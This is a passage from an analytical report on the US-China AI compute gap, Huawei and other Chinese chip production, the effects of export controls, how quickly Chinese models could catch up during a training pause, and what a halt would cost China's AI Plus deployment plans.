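Huawei will make a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, but they will supply less than 4 per cent as much computing power. The real gap is probably larger, because the chips' performance ratings don't account for Huawei's weaker software. The Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, cites a lower estimate for Huawei's output, of 1 to 2 per cent of American production. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's best chip to be about 17.5 times as fast on paper as Huawei's by 2027, up from about seven times now.

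Huawei could not repeat its 2026 output from Chinese parts alone. About 750,000 of that year's 1.5 million chips are 950PRs, which don't use high-bandwidth memory. About 510,000 more use stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory. Only about 240,000 contain high-bandwidth memory made in China.

Even so, the business is growing fast. Huawei expects about $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* (2026). Other Chinese companies also make AI chips, though estimates of their output are harder to find. Alibaba's Zhenwu 810E, announced in January, is roughly comparable to Nvidia's H20 but has less than a quarter of its memory bandwidth, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction*. Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, is launching a successor this year and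 plans to mass-produce two more chips in 2027, Global Times' *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips* (2026) reports. Baidu plans one chip for 2026 and another for 2027. All these companies compete with Huawei for Chinese memory. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's share of CXMT's output will fall from 75 per cent in 2026 to 65 per cent in 2028, so some of their growth will use memory that Huawei would otherwise get.

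### The compute gap to 2030

Rhodium Group compares the total AI compute installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese firms, including what they import or rent abroad. Its two scenarios assume different American policies and then vary the growth of Chinese chip production.

| US policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030, weak Chinese production | Gap in 2030, strong Chinese production |
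|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional: Chinese firms rent American compute through the large US cloud companies | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict: the US enforces controls on rentals and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences | 12 times, up from 6 | 17 times | 5 times |

Both policies require the United States to shut down smuggling and unregulated rentals first. The transactional policy would then let Chinese firms rent through a channel that the US government controls.

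American policy makes the most difference if China's chip factories do poorly. In that case, strict enforcement leaves a gap of 17 in 2030 instead of 5. If the factories do well, it leaves a gap of 5 instead of 3. The Chinese government therefore has less to fear from strict controls if it is confident in its chip industry.

### Why other estimates look so much worse for China

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4 per cent of Nvidia's aggregate computing power in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. The same figures appear in the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which assumes that Huawei will make two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. It calls those assumptions very aggressive, and Epoch AI now expects half a million fewer chips in 2026. Huawei's share falls even as its production doubles because Nvidia's total computing power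 grows about twice as fast.

These percentages compare one year's production at two companies, whereas Rhodium Group's ratios compare the chips that American and Chinese firms can use, including those from earlier years. The American total includes chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves and leaves out Nvidia chips installed elsewhere. The Chinese total includes many chips made by non-Chinese companies.

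Smuggled chips and chips rented abroad probably make up almost half of China's AI compute, according to Grunewald's *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026). He estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China under the new licences by November. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) puts the restricted Nvidia chips that have ended up in China at more than 1.5 gigawatts. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report based on the South China Morning Post, put Chinese rentals abroad in 2026 at the equivalent of one million H100s, more than Huawei's entire output for the year. It forecast 2.8 million by the end of 2027, but it appeared before the November rule on rentals.

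China's dependence on foreign chips helps explain why Rhodium Group expects strict enforcement to double the gap. The gap is a ratio, so it doubles if Chinese firms have half the compute they otherwise would. Chips already smuggled into China will stay there, so the loss would have to come from cancelled rentals and fewer new imports.

Estimates that measure similar things agree fairly well. Anthropic also cites a study in which tighter restrictions would give the United States about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector, close to Rhodium Group's 12. A researcher quoted in EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) attributed about 70 per cent of the world's AI computing to the United States and 10 per cent to China, a ratio of seven. The ratio of usable compute is the better guide to China's position at the start of a pause, while the production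 figures are more useful for estimating whether that ratio would rise or fall if China had to rely on its own chips.

### What would accumulate during a pause

During a halt, engineers at SMIC and CXMT would keep learning by processing wafers, and both China and the United States would accumulate chips. The effect on China depends on whether it needs a certain number of chips or a certain share of the total.

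Under a ceiling on training, the target stays fixed, so China needs a fixed amount of computing power to reach it. Suppose, for illustration, that training a model at the ceiling takes a million H100-equivalents running for three months. Half a million could do the same work in about six months. Huawei's 2026 output alone would almost be enough in theory, if Chinese companies could spare the chips from serving customers and the software worked well enough.

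After the restart, as in the earlier worked example, the ratio matters. If the United States has a stock U and adds u, while China has C and adds c, the new ratio is

**(U + u) / (C + c)**

The new ratio is lower than the old one only if u/c is lower than U/C. Suppose the United States starts with six units of compute and China with one. If the United States adds six units and China adds half a unit, China's stock grows by 50 per cent, but the ratio rises from 6 to 8.

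Nvidia currently produces about 25 times as much computing power as Huawei, several times the ratio between the existing stocks. If China had to rely on chips like Huawei's, its stock would grow every year, but the gap would still widen. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei would produce just under a million H100-equivalents in 2028 if it used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Adding its 2026 output, and leaving out 2027, brings the total to about 1.8 million, enough for the illustrative run at the ceiling. Nvidia would produce about 120 million in 2026 and 2028 combined.

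Huawei's memory shortage should ease, but its weaker chips would then hold it back. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei can get from Chinese suppliers, and 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte. Together, these give Nvidia nearly 200 times as much total computing power. By 2028, the estimated memory gap falls to 11 times, but the gap in computing power per gigabyte grows to 9 times, so Nvidia still has about 100 times as much in total.

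In an optimistic case for Chinese memory, Huawei might make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. Nvidia would still make about seven times as many, even if its output had not grown since 2028. The more favorable for China of Rhodium Group's two strict scenarios therefore looks hard to reach. In that scenario, the ratio of US to Chinese compute falls from 12 in 2027 to 5 in 2030, which requires the United States to add fewer than five units of compute for each one that Chinese firms add. For that to happen, other Chinese chipmakers would have to contribute a great deal, or a large share of Nvidia's chips would have to go to other countries.

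The restart date also matters. A two-year pause that began in early 2027 would end before the first Ascend chip with stacked logic and well before Chinese lithography machines could make much difference. China would have more memory by then but would still have much slower chips. A pause lasting into the 2030s would give the longer-term projects time to produce results, if they work, though Nvidia would also have more time.

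A halt could still narrow the ratio by reducing American demand. In China, supply limits the number of AI chips, so Chinese companies would probably keep buying all they could get. American companies buy some of their chips for training, and if a halt made them order fewer, u would fall while c stayed much the same. The size of this effect depends on how far inference could replace training as a use for chips.

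A halt would, however, set back Huawei's software. Nvidia has had years of feedback from laboratories training frontier models on its chips, while Huawei is only starting to get it. A halt would interrupt that feedback just as the controls are pushing Chinese laboratories towards domestic chips. Under a ceiling, laboratories could keep training on Huawei's chips until they reached the limit.

Chinese chips also do somewhat better at inference, which a training-only pause would still allow. Much of inference depends more on memory bandwidth than on processing speed. Huawei's output measured by bandwidth, counting only chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory, is 1.4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 3.2 per cent in 2028. Measured by processing speed, it is about 1 per cent in 2028.

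### Do the controls speed up self-reliance?

Many critics of the controls say they have helped the Chinese chip industry they were meant to hold back. Tech Policy Press' *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* argues that uncertainty about American supplies convinced Chinese firms and officials that they had to build their own chips, and that Huawei gained most. Some evidence supports this. Lawfare reports that Federal Reserve researchers found that Chinese firms under export controls turn to suppliers outside the United States, including Chinese ones. Martin Lau, Tencent's president, told analysts in November 2026 that the new restrictions would "speed up" the domestic chip industry.

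Anthropic replies that China's big semiconductor programmes began years before the controls, and that its chipmakers are still far behind. It also quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who wanted American chips and dismissed the worry that importing them would slow self-sufficiency. Anthropic has a commercial interest, but its point about the dates is fair. Beijing wanted its own chip industry anyway, so the controls can't explain all of the industry's growth.

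Optimists usually cite the share of Chinese demand that domestic chips meet. Bernstein Research analysts expect it to rise from 17 per cent in 2023 to 55 per cent in 2027, and domestic capacity to exceed demand by 2028, according to the trade publication Forkast. But the share also rises when imports fall. If a country buys 60 chips abroad and makes 20, its domestic share is 25 per cent. If imports then fall to 20 and production rises to 24, the share rises to about 55 per cent, even though the country gets only 44 chips instead of 80.

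A ban on finished chips sends Chinese customers to Huawei and T-Head, which gives those companies revenue and experience. Controls on lithography machines and memory limit what they can do with that revenue. The critics are probably right about chip bans, but the bottlenecks that worry Epoch AI most come from the lithography and memory controls.

The best recent evidence that the controls are constraining Chinese AI companies comes from Tencent's and Alibaba's earnings calls, held days after the November rule came out. *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that Lau said the next version of Tencent's Hunyuan model would now take longer to train. "It sets everyone back in China," he told analysts. He said the company faced constraints on both the compute it rents and the compute it builds (TMTPost, 2026, *腾讯：可能需要更长时间才能推出下一个版本模型*). *小微日活3000万*, by the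 Chinese commentator 卫夕指北 (2026), notes that Tencent has also exited some prepaid contracts for computing power. Tencent's capital spending in the quarter was more than six times what it had been a year earlier, so money was not the obvious problem.

Alibaba's cloud and AI revenue grew by 53 per cent in the same quarter. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, suggested that cloud growth could slow to 30 to 45 per cent before returning to at least 50 per cent in 2028. Alibaba may also lower its target of more than 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2032, according to Caixin's *阿里受芯片管制下调短期云业务增速预期 即时零售明显减亏* (2026). Z.ai, another Chinese laboratory, has postponed its next model because of the restrictions, EconoTimes reports, and prices for controlled chips in China have risen.

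These are mostly forecasts by companies that had known about the rule for only a few days, and existing rental suppliers have until February to obtain licences. The forecasts are still informative because listed companies rarely want to tell investors that their growth will slow.

Wu was much more optimistic about T-Head. Ganglani quotes him as saying that its current chips can already support the training of very large models. Yicai Global's *China’s Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* reports a slightly weaker claim, that Alibaba is training its next Qwen model on its own chips and expects them to fully support very large models by the first quarter of 2027. Wu expects T-Head to supply the vast majority of Alibaba's new AI chips after 2027. Alibaba plans to list T-Head in Hong Kong, so it has a reason to promote the chips. But if the new Qwen performs well, it will be stronger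 evidence for self-reliance than any projection of market share.

Lau and Wu describe a Chinese chip industry that is growing faster because of the export controls, and a shortage that will last until the industry has grown enough. The controls therefore hurt China in 2027 and perhaps 2028, before any benefit arrives. If Beijing pauses at all, that is a reason to pause early, since a halt in those years would also stop American laboratories from using their advantage in training. Tencent's executives expected the rule to delay their next model but saw no effect on the cloud business, which mainly runs inference. They said inference could run on a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips.

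## How fast Chinese models would catch up with a frontier that stands still

During a ceiling, China's position would depend on how far its models are behind the best American ones and how fast they could keep improving once the American models stopped. Estimates of the gap run from about six weeks to eight months. The rate of improvement is harder to estimate because Chinese laboratories learn partly from the American models.

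### Estimates of the capability gap

Most estimates start from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. Epoch AI combines many of them into its Capabilities Index. As scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains, the method gives each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a, gives each AI model a capability C, and looks for the values that best predict all the known scores. In the usual form of such models,

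**expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))**

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. Because all the benchmarks share one scale, Epoch AI can compare models tested on different benchmarks.

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, ran its own tests of DeepSeek V4 and several American models on nine benchmarks in cyber security, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Two of the benchmarks use tasks kept from developers, so the models could not have been trained on them.

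Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, compares current models with its Intelligence Index, whose tests change between versions. Its Progress Index keeps a common scale over time. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses the Progress Index to find the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as high as each new open-weight model. The latest Intelligence Index scores below come from a December 2026 TMTPost column.

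| Estimate | Chinese model | Gap to the US frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, average since 2023 | The best at each date | 7 months, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, 2026 | DeepSeek V4 | About 8 months |
| scaling01, July 2026, from Epoch AI's index | Kimi K3 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| scaling01, July 2026, from the Intelligence Index | Kimi K3 | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Raschka, December 2026, from the Progress Index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
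| Intelligence Index after its October 2026 revision | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 47 points, against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 |

The estimates disagree mainly because they rely on tests of different abilities. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, it published results on 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them. scaling01 points out that 24 of the 35 tested vision or agent work, and none tested cyber security, biology or advanced mathematics. K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, an OpenAI model then seven months old, on Epoch AI's hard mathematics problems. It was further behind the top US models in a joint British and American government test of the ability to exploit software flaws. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that K3 scored 32.2 per cent and the top US models averaged 76.2. The test had only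 41 tasks, so CAISI, a US government agency, attaches a wide margin of error to K3's score.

The measured lag also depends on whether developers can see the tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared open-weight and closed models on 17 benchmarks and found that the open-weight models were 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Laboratories can tune a model to a public test, and the test's questions can leak into the training data by accident. When Artificial Analysis revised its Intelligence Index in October 2026, it added more private tests, along with real software engineering and scientific research tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro then fell from fourth place to twelfth, although the model had not changed.

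The timing of the estimates explains more of the spread. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, only because 29 days had passed. A new Chinese release would shorten the lag again, so an estimate made just after a launch makes China look closer than one made just before.

Gaps measured in points are also hard to convert into months, because the conversion depends on how fast the frontier is moving. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, have trailed closed ones by 8 points on Epoch AI's index, which Epoch AI equates to four months. At the frontier's long-run pace, which Epoch AI puts at 14 points a year, 8 points would be seven months. The frontier has probably been moving faster in 2026, so 8 points now represents less time. Percentages are even harder to interpret. According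 to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), Stanford's AI Index put the difference between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent. But when both countries' models score near the maximum on a test, a few per cent can hide a large difference in ability.

Together, the estimates suggest that Chinese models are about three months behind in everyday coding and agent work and four to eight months behind across a broader range of tasks. Ahmed (2026) writes in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could widen the lag to as much as nine months.

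### From the lag to the catch-up time

These estimates measure how long ago American models were as good as the best Chinese ones are now. Under a ceiling, the relevant figure is how long China will take to reach the current American level. The two are equal only if Chinese laboratories make the same progress as fast as American ones did.

scaling01 made a forecast of this second kind. The target was Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic released only to selected organisations in April 2026, with an estimated 161 points on Epoch AI's index. Kimi K3 had about 155.5 in July, and Moonshot was gaining 13.8 points a year. At that pace the remaining 5.5 points would take it about five months. The fitted trend for Moonshot alone reaches the target in late December 2026, 8.6 months after Mythos Preview came out, and the trend for all Chinese laboratories reaches it in March 2027, after 11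 months.

Chinese models
took a similar time to catch up in past cases. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up?* reports that DeepSeek V3 matched OpenAI's GPT-4o on the benchmarks of that period in December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o's release. In Raschka's data, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro overtook Claude Fable 5 within five months. The lag of Moonshot's models at release also fell, from 95 days for K3 to 64 days for K3.1 Pro.

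The most favourable figures for the followers come from Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which uses data from the evaluator METR on how long a task, measured in human working time, a model can complete half the time. Closed models handled tasks 1.74 times as long as open ones, a lag of about 4.4 months. But open models were doubling their task length every 3.9 months and closed ones every 5.5. If the closed models had stopped, the open ones would have needed

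**log₂(1.74) × 3.9 = 0.80 × 3.9 = 3.1 months**

to draw level. Against closed models that kept improving, they would have needed about 11 months.

The evidence thus suggests that catching up with a fixed public target takes roughly three to eleven months, somewhat less than the 14 months in the earlier illustration. But the followers in all these cases could still rent American chips and learn from newer American models. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) therefore separates what Chinese laboratories achieve with their own talent, data and compute from what they get from the United States through channels such as smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and returning researchers. If much of China's progress comes through those channels, its past speed is a poor guide to how fast it would catch up during a pause.

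### Algorithms, published research, staff and open weights

Laboratories with about a tenth of their rivals' compute stay close behind them, but Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) doubts that necessity makes them innovate faster. DeepSeek did develop a way to shrink the memory a model needs while running and a method of reinforcement learning that uses less compute. But experiments take up most of the compute that AI companies use, which favours the laboratories that have more of it. Google produced the transformer design behind today's language models and OpenAI produced the first reasoning models, and neither company was ever short of chips.

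Under a ceiling, Chinese laboratories could keep using their own discoveries until they reached the limit. Under a halt, that would depend on whether the agreement covered research or only large training runs. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs. A halt on large runs alone would leave most of that work legal, and both countries would build up methods to use after the restart, the United States probably more than China. Banning the experiments would prevent this, but thousands of small jobs would be much harder to inspect than a few big ones.

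Copying published or leaked ideas takes less time and compute than inventing them, because followers know what works and can direct their compute there. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI showed in 2024 that a model could be trained to reason at length before answering, several laboratories did the same within months, including DeepSeek with R1. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. A very rough guess for OpenAI's o1 is ten times as many.

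Ideas also travel the other way, though. A follower that learned a rival's method on the day of release would still need perhaps three months to train a new model. Under a ceiling, American laboratories would produce fewer new results for others to copy, but Chinese researchers could work through the existing ones. A halt would let them study those results but not apply them at full scale.

Researchers who change employers take unpublished knowledge with them, and at present the United States gains more from this than China does. OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for China's lower cost of living, and most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay. If a pause led American companies to cut their research teams, some of these researchers might return to China with what they had learned over several years.

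American open-weight models are now of limited use to China's leading developers, because Chinese ones are better. In December, the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about three months behind China's Kimi K3.1 Pro by Raschka's measure. Well-known American developers build products on Chinese models, according to Hsiao (2026), *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*.

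Open weights matter more for spreading progress within China. aiproem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the "Months Behind" Myth in LLM Labs* cites people in the industry who say that other Chinese laboratories can start from DeepSeek's open base model and close much of the gap with further training. Under a ceiling, the first Chinese laboratory to reach it could bring all the others to the same level by publishing its weights.

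### The dispute over distillation

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to train their own models, a practice called distillation. China's commerce ministry denied the accusation. Besides training on Claude's answers, a laboratory can have Claude grade the answers its own models give. Anthropic later said that Chinese laboratories also use American models as research tools, and cited a Chinese state-owned outlet that called distillation the "back door" on which those laboratories depend.

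The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much the Chinese models gained. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from Claude. By comparison, about 4 billion were enough to transfer much of R1's reasoning ability to smaller models. One with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 per cent on a mathematics competition, against 79.8 for R1. One with 1.5 billion scored 28.9, so a model must be large enough to learn well from the data. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the compute a follower needs severalfold, but probably not tenfold.

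*Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that distillation matters less than that, and that losing it would not slow Chinese progress much. According to the paper, a stronger model's answers are a good way to start teaching a model to reason, but they are far from the main source of that progress. Epoch AI agrees in part, because a model also needs large-scale reinforcement learning on its own attempts to reason well in many settings.

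Kimi K3 was close to American models in coding but far behind in exploiting software flaws. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the difference. American companies restrict what their models will do in cyber attacks, which would leave little to copy. But Moonshot may also have put less effort into that skill.

Under a ceiling, Chinese laboratories could at first distill the frozen American models much as they do now. Like diffusion in Gan's model, distillation would yield less as the gap closed, and closing the last part of it would require original work. Chinese laboratories would need that work sooner if American companies managed to block the fake accounts. On present evidence, a block would probably delay China's catch-up but not prevent it.

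Under a halt, distillation could become a loophole. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so training a 32-billion-parameter model on 4 billion tokens takes about

**6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (4 × 10⁹) ≈ 8 × 10²⁰ operations**

This is about one five-thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for R1. A halt that banned only large training runs would permit thousands of such jobs, and Chinese laboratories could keep improving their existing models by training them on answers from American models. Their existing models would limit how much they could copy this way. Still, a halt would hold the gap constant only if it also covered fine-tuning, or if American companies cut off access to their models.

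### Models that American laboratories have not released

Comparisons of public models leave out the strongest American ones. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. Selected customers got it on 7 April, and the public got Claude Fable 5, which scores about the same, on 9 June. Anthropic therefore had that level of capability about three and a half months before the public did. If the same delay applied in December, Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag of 93 days behind public models would become a lag of about six and a half months behind in-house models.

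The true figure could be larger or smaller. The February version may have been weaker than the one released in April, and Chinese labs also have unreleased models. But scaling01 thinks American labs test for safety much more thoroughly, which could account for a month of the difference.

Chinese and US models can appear tied when US companies have stronger models they haven't released. When Kimi K3 came out in the summer of 2026, Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). At about the same time, scaling01 suspected that Anthropic and OpenAI had already finished training Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 and were holding them back because of their dangerous capabilities and an unclear legal situation. Fable 5.1 came out about seven weeks after K3's announcement. In late November, Axios reported that both companies again had internal models far more powerful than their public ones.

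Outsiders can't tell how large this hidden lead is. Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI said in September that the laboratories probably had no particular finding that justified much more alarm than the public evidence (Lambert 2026, *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain*). But he was talking about signs of runaway self-improvement, and a laboratory could have a model six months ahead of any public one without seeing such signs.

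A hidden model is much harder for Chinese laboratories to match than a public one, because they cannot distil a model without access to it or reproduce a result they have never heard of. They could still steal the model or learn from staff who leave its developer, but neither is certain.

How much this matters would depend on how the agreement defines the ceiling. If negotiators set it at the level of the best public model, some American models would exceed it on the first day, and negotiators would have to decide whether their owners could keep using them. If they set it at the level of the best internal model, China would be allowed to catch up with a model it could neither see nor copy. In either case, a pause that restricted only training would let American companies use their unreleased models to work on algorithms, chip design and security. Chinese models could match every American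 model on sale and still be a generation behind the unreleased ones. A Chinese negotiator would therefore have good reason to demand disclosure of internal models before agreeing on a level.

### What temporary parity is worth

If China needs three to eleven months to reach the public frontier, a one-year ceiling would give it one to nine months of parity, and a two-year ceiling would give it 13 to 21 months. Doubling the length of the pause would therefore more than double China's time at parity. A six-month ceiling might end before China caught up.

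During those months Chinese companies could offer models as good as any the Americans sold, and the Chinese government would have less to fear from a better American model, at least a public one. The restart would reopen the gap, which depends mainly on chips. American companies might also restart with better training data, because they could keep collecting feedback from their users throughout a training-only pause. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that closed laboratories will pull ahead by training directly on such feedback.

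China would keep some of what it gained during the pause. Its engineers would have experience training frontier models, their methods would still work after the restart, and they could again learn from new American advances. But Chinese laboratories would gain much of that experience without a pause too, only later and when the American frontier was further ahead, so most of the added benefit of a pause would be parity itself. Parity would be most valuable to Beijing if the two governments had to negotiate an extension, or the terms of the restart, while parity lasted.

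## Growth from deploying AI, and what a training halt would cost it

A training halt could slow China's economy as well as change its position relative to the United States. That loss, part of D in the earlier sum, depends on how much growth China can get from the AI models it already has. Government policy focuses mostly on spreading AI through the economy, which a training-only pause would still allow.

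### The AI Plus policy

The State Council (2025), China's cabinet, set out the policy, known as AI Plus, in a document addressed to every ministry and province. It covers six fields: science and technology, industry (including farming and services), consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. It also sets three dates:

- By 2027, the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents should exceed 70 per cent.
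- By 2030, the rate should exceed 90 per cent, and the "intelligent economy" should be a major source of growth.
- By 2035, China should have fully entered a new stage of intelligent economy and society.

The 2027 target is vague. The document doesn't define the rate, and its category of smart devices includes phones, computers, cars, robots and wearables. China could get a long way towards 70 per cent by selling new phones and cars with some AI in them.

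The 15th Five-Year Plan (2026–2030) repeats the six fields. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert responses to the plan, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics counts 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the 2021 plan. One of the plan's aims, in Euclera's translation, is to "seize strategic advantages in AI industrial applications".

Adoption is growing quickly. By the end of June 2026 more than 700 million people in China, over half the population, used generative AI, according to Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026). That was up from 602 million six months earlier, according to Xinhua's *China's internet user base hits 1.125 billion as AI adoption surges* (2026). Many people use it for simple tasks. Yicai Global's *China’s AI Users Top 700 Million as Adoption Rate Exceeds 50%* (2026) reports that 76 per cent of users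 ask it questions, 48 per cent process images or videos and 38 per cent work on text. These figures count people, so they don't measure progress towards the target for devices and agents.

Companies are further behind. Wang Weiming, chief engineer of the industry ministry, said that just over 30 per cent of manufacturers with annual sales above 20 million yuan use AI, according to Xinhua's *1일 평균 사용량 140조 개 이상...中 토큰 경제, 新 성장 동력으로 부상* (2026).

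Officials also cite the number of tokens that models process each day. It averaged 140 trillion in March 2026, up more than 40 per cent from the end of 2025 (TechNode, 2026). By June it was over 500 trillion, according to *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (TechNode, 2026). That is more than three and a half times the March figure, so the two may not count the same things. Even the lower figure comes to 200,000 tokens a day for each of the 700 million users, more than most people could read, so agents, video generation and business software probably account for most of it.

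A token count measures activity rather than economic value. An analyst quoted in *Libro azul de Wuzhen* (2026) pointed out that making a short drama with AI can take many more tokens than writing an article.

### Why a halt might cost little

The argument that a halt would do little economic harm to China is that Beijing's growth plans depend on using AI, and existing models are good enough for most of the planned uses. A training-only pause wouldn't restrict use, so companies could keep putting AI into factories, offices and hospitals.

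The policy documents support the claim about Beijing's plans, and so does the German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push*, which concludes that Beijing is putting broad deployment ahead of an exclusive focus on frontier innovation. Some of the planned gains need neither better models nor more chips. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China writes in the DigiChina forum that China's cloud utilisation rate is about 28 per cent, against roughly 60 per cent in the United States, because many state companies and agencies run their own small data centres. Moving their work to large cloud providers would get more out of the same hardware.

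Official growth figures include the industries that supply AI as well as those that use it, so they don't measure growth from deployment alone. TechNode reports that output of special electronic materials rose 32.5 per cent in the first quarter of 2026. A training halt could reduce demand for such products even if every existing model stayed in use.

### Are existing models good enough?

Wang said that automated visual inspection is already more than six times as efficient as inspection by people, and that AI has shortened preclinical research on some new drugs by 40 per cent. These are successes selected by a ministry rather than averages, but neither obviously depends on a frontier language model.

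*Generative AI at Work* (2023), a study of American customer support by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, gives firmer evidence. It followed 5,179 agents as their company introduced an AI assistant. The agents resolved 14 per cent more problems an hour on average, with novices improving by 34 per cent and experienced staff hardly at all. The assistant used an OpenAI model older than ChatGPT, so a company can get gains of this size from a model far behind today's best.

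That study holds the model fixed and cannot show what a better one would add. A rough way to think about the difference is

**Gain in output = share of firms using AI × share of their work it can do × saving on that work**

A training halt still lets firms adopt AI but limits growth in the share of work AI can do. The numbers below are illustrative, except that the starting share of firms using AI is close to Wang's figure for manufacturers. The saving is 25 per cent throughout.

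| Situation | Firms using AI | Share of work AI can do | Gain in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 30% | 20% | 1.5% |
| After a two-year halt | 50% | 20% | 2.5% |
| After a two-year halt that frees chips for users | 60% | 20% | 3.0% |
| After two years without a halt, fast model progress | 50% | 30% | 3.75% |
| After two years without a halt, slow model progress | 50% | 22% | 2.75% |

With fast progress, the halt leaves output lower by 1.25 per cent of the baseline after two years. Much of this growth is only delayed, because China could still adopt the better models once training resumed. If the shortfall grew evenly over the two years and shrank evenly to zero over the next two, the total loss would be about 2.5 per cent of one year's output. With slow progress, the halt lowers output by only a quarter of a percentage point, and China gains slightly overall if the halt frees enough chips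 for users.

Economists disagree widely about the share of work that AI can do. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu assumed that AI would affect only about 5 per cent of tasks over ten years, and estimated that it would raise American productivity by at most 0.66 per cent in that time. He made the estimate before agents could carry out long pieces of work, so it probably understates what existing models can do. Estimates of the gains depend heavily on what the models can do.

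Some Chinese evidence suggests that better models bring much more use. Tencent said its Hunyuan 3 model received 68 times as many token calls in its first week as Hunyuan 2, according to TechNode. A launch week is a poor guide to lasting demand, and the older model may have had few users. But Xinhua cites Zhou Zhifeng, a partner at the venture capital firm Qiming, who says coding and agent work consumes tokens on a different scale from the chat applications of the past few years. The AI Plus targets include agents, so progress in agent ability bears directly on those targets.

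Progress may already be slowing. In August, TechNode cited industry representatives who said that the time between model updates had fallen from about three months to between four and six weeks. But by mid-November, Caixin's *分析｜算力掣肘下 国产AI实验室如何保增长* (2026) reported that updates had slowed and that several Chinese laboratories were looking for growth in application suites and in harnesses, the software that lets a model use tools and carry out tasks. Later that month, The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* described pressure on the laboratories from the new US rule and from American companies' measures against copying. If these pressures last, the slow-progress row is the better comparison, and a halt would cost China less.

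A halt that covered fine-tuning could do more damage to AI Plus than a ban on the largest training runs. The Five-Year Plan calls for industry-specific models alongside general ones, and for datasets in energy, transport, manufacturing, education, health care and finance. Developers often make the industry-specific ones by fine-tuning a general model. Including fine-tuning in the halt would close the distillation loophole described earlier, but it would also stop Chinese companies from adapting models to their factories and hospitals.

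### The shortage of compute for users

Chinese companies would be free to use AI during a halt, but many already can't get as much as they want. Moonshot suspended new subscriptions in July 2026 because demand for Kimi K3 exceeded its computing power (Shen, 2026, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*). Caixin reported that DeepSeek users began hitting limits on its chat service on 15 November.

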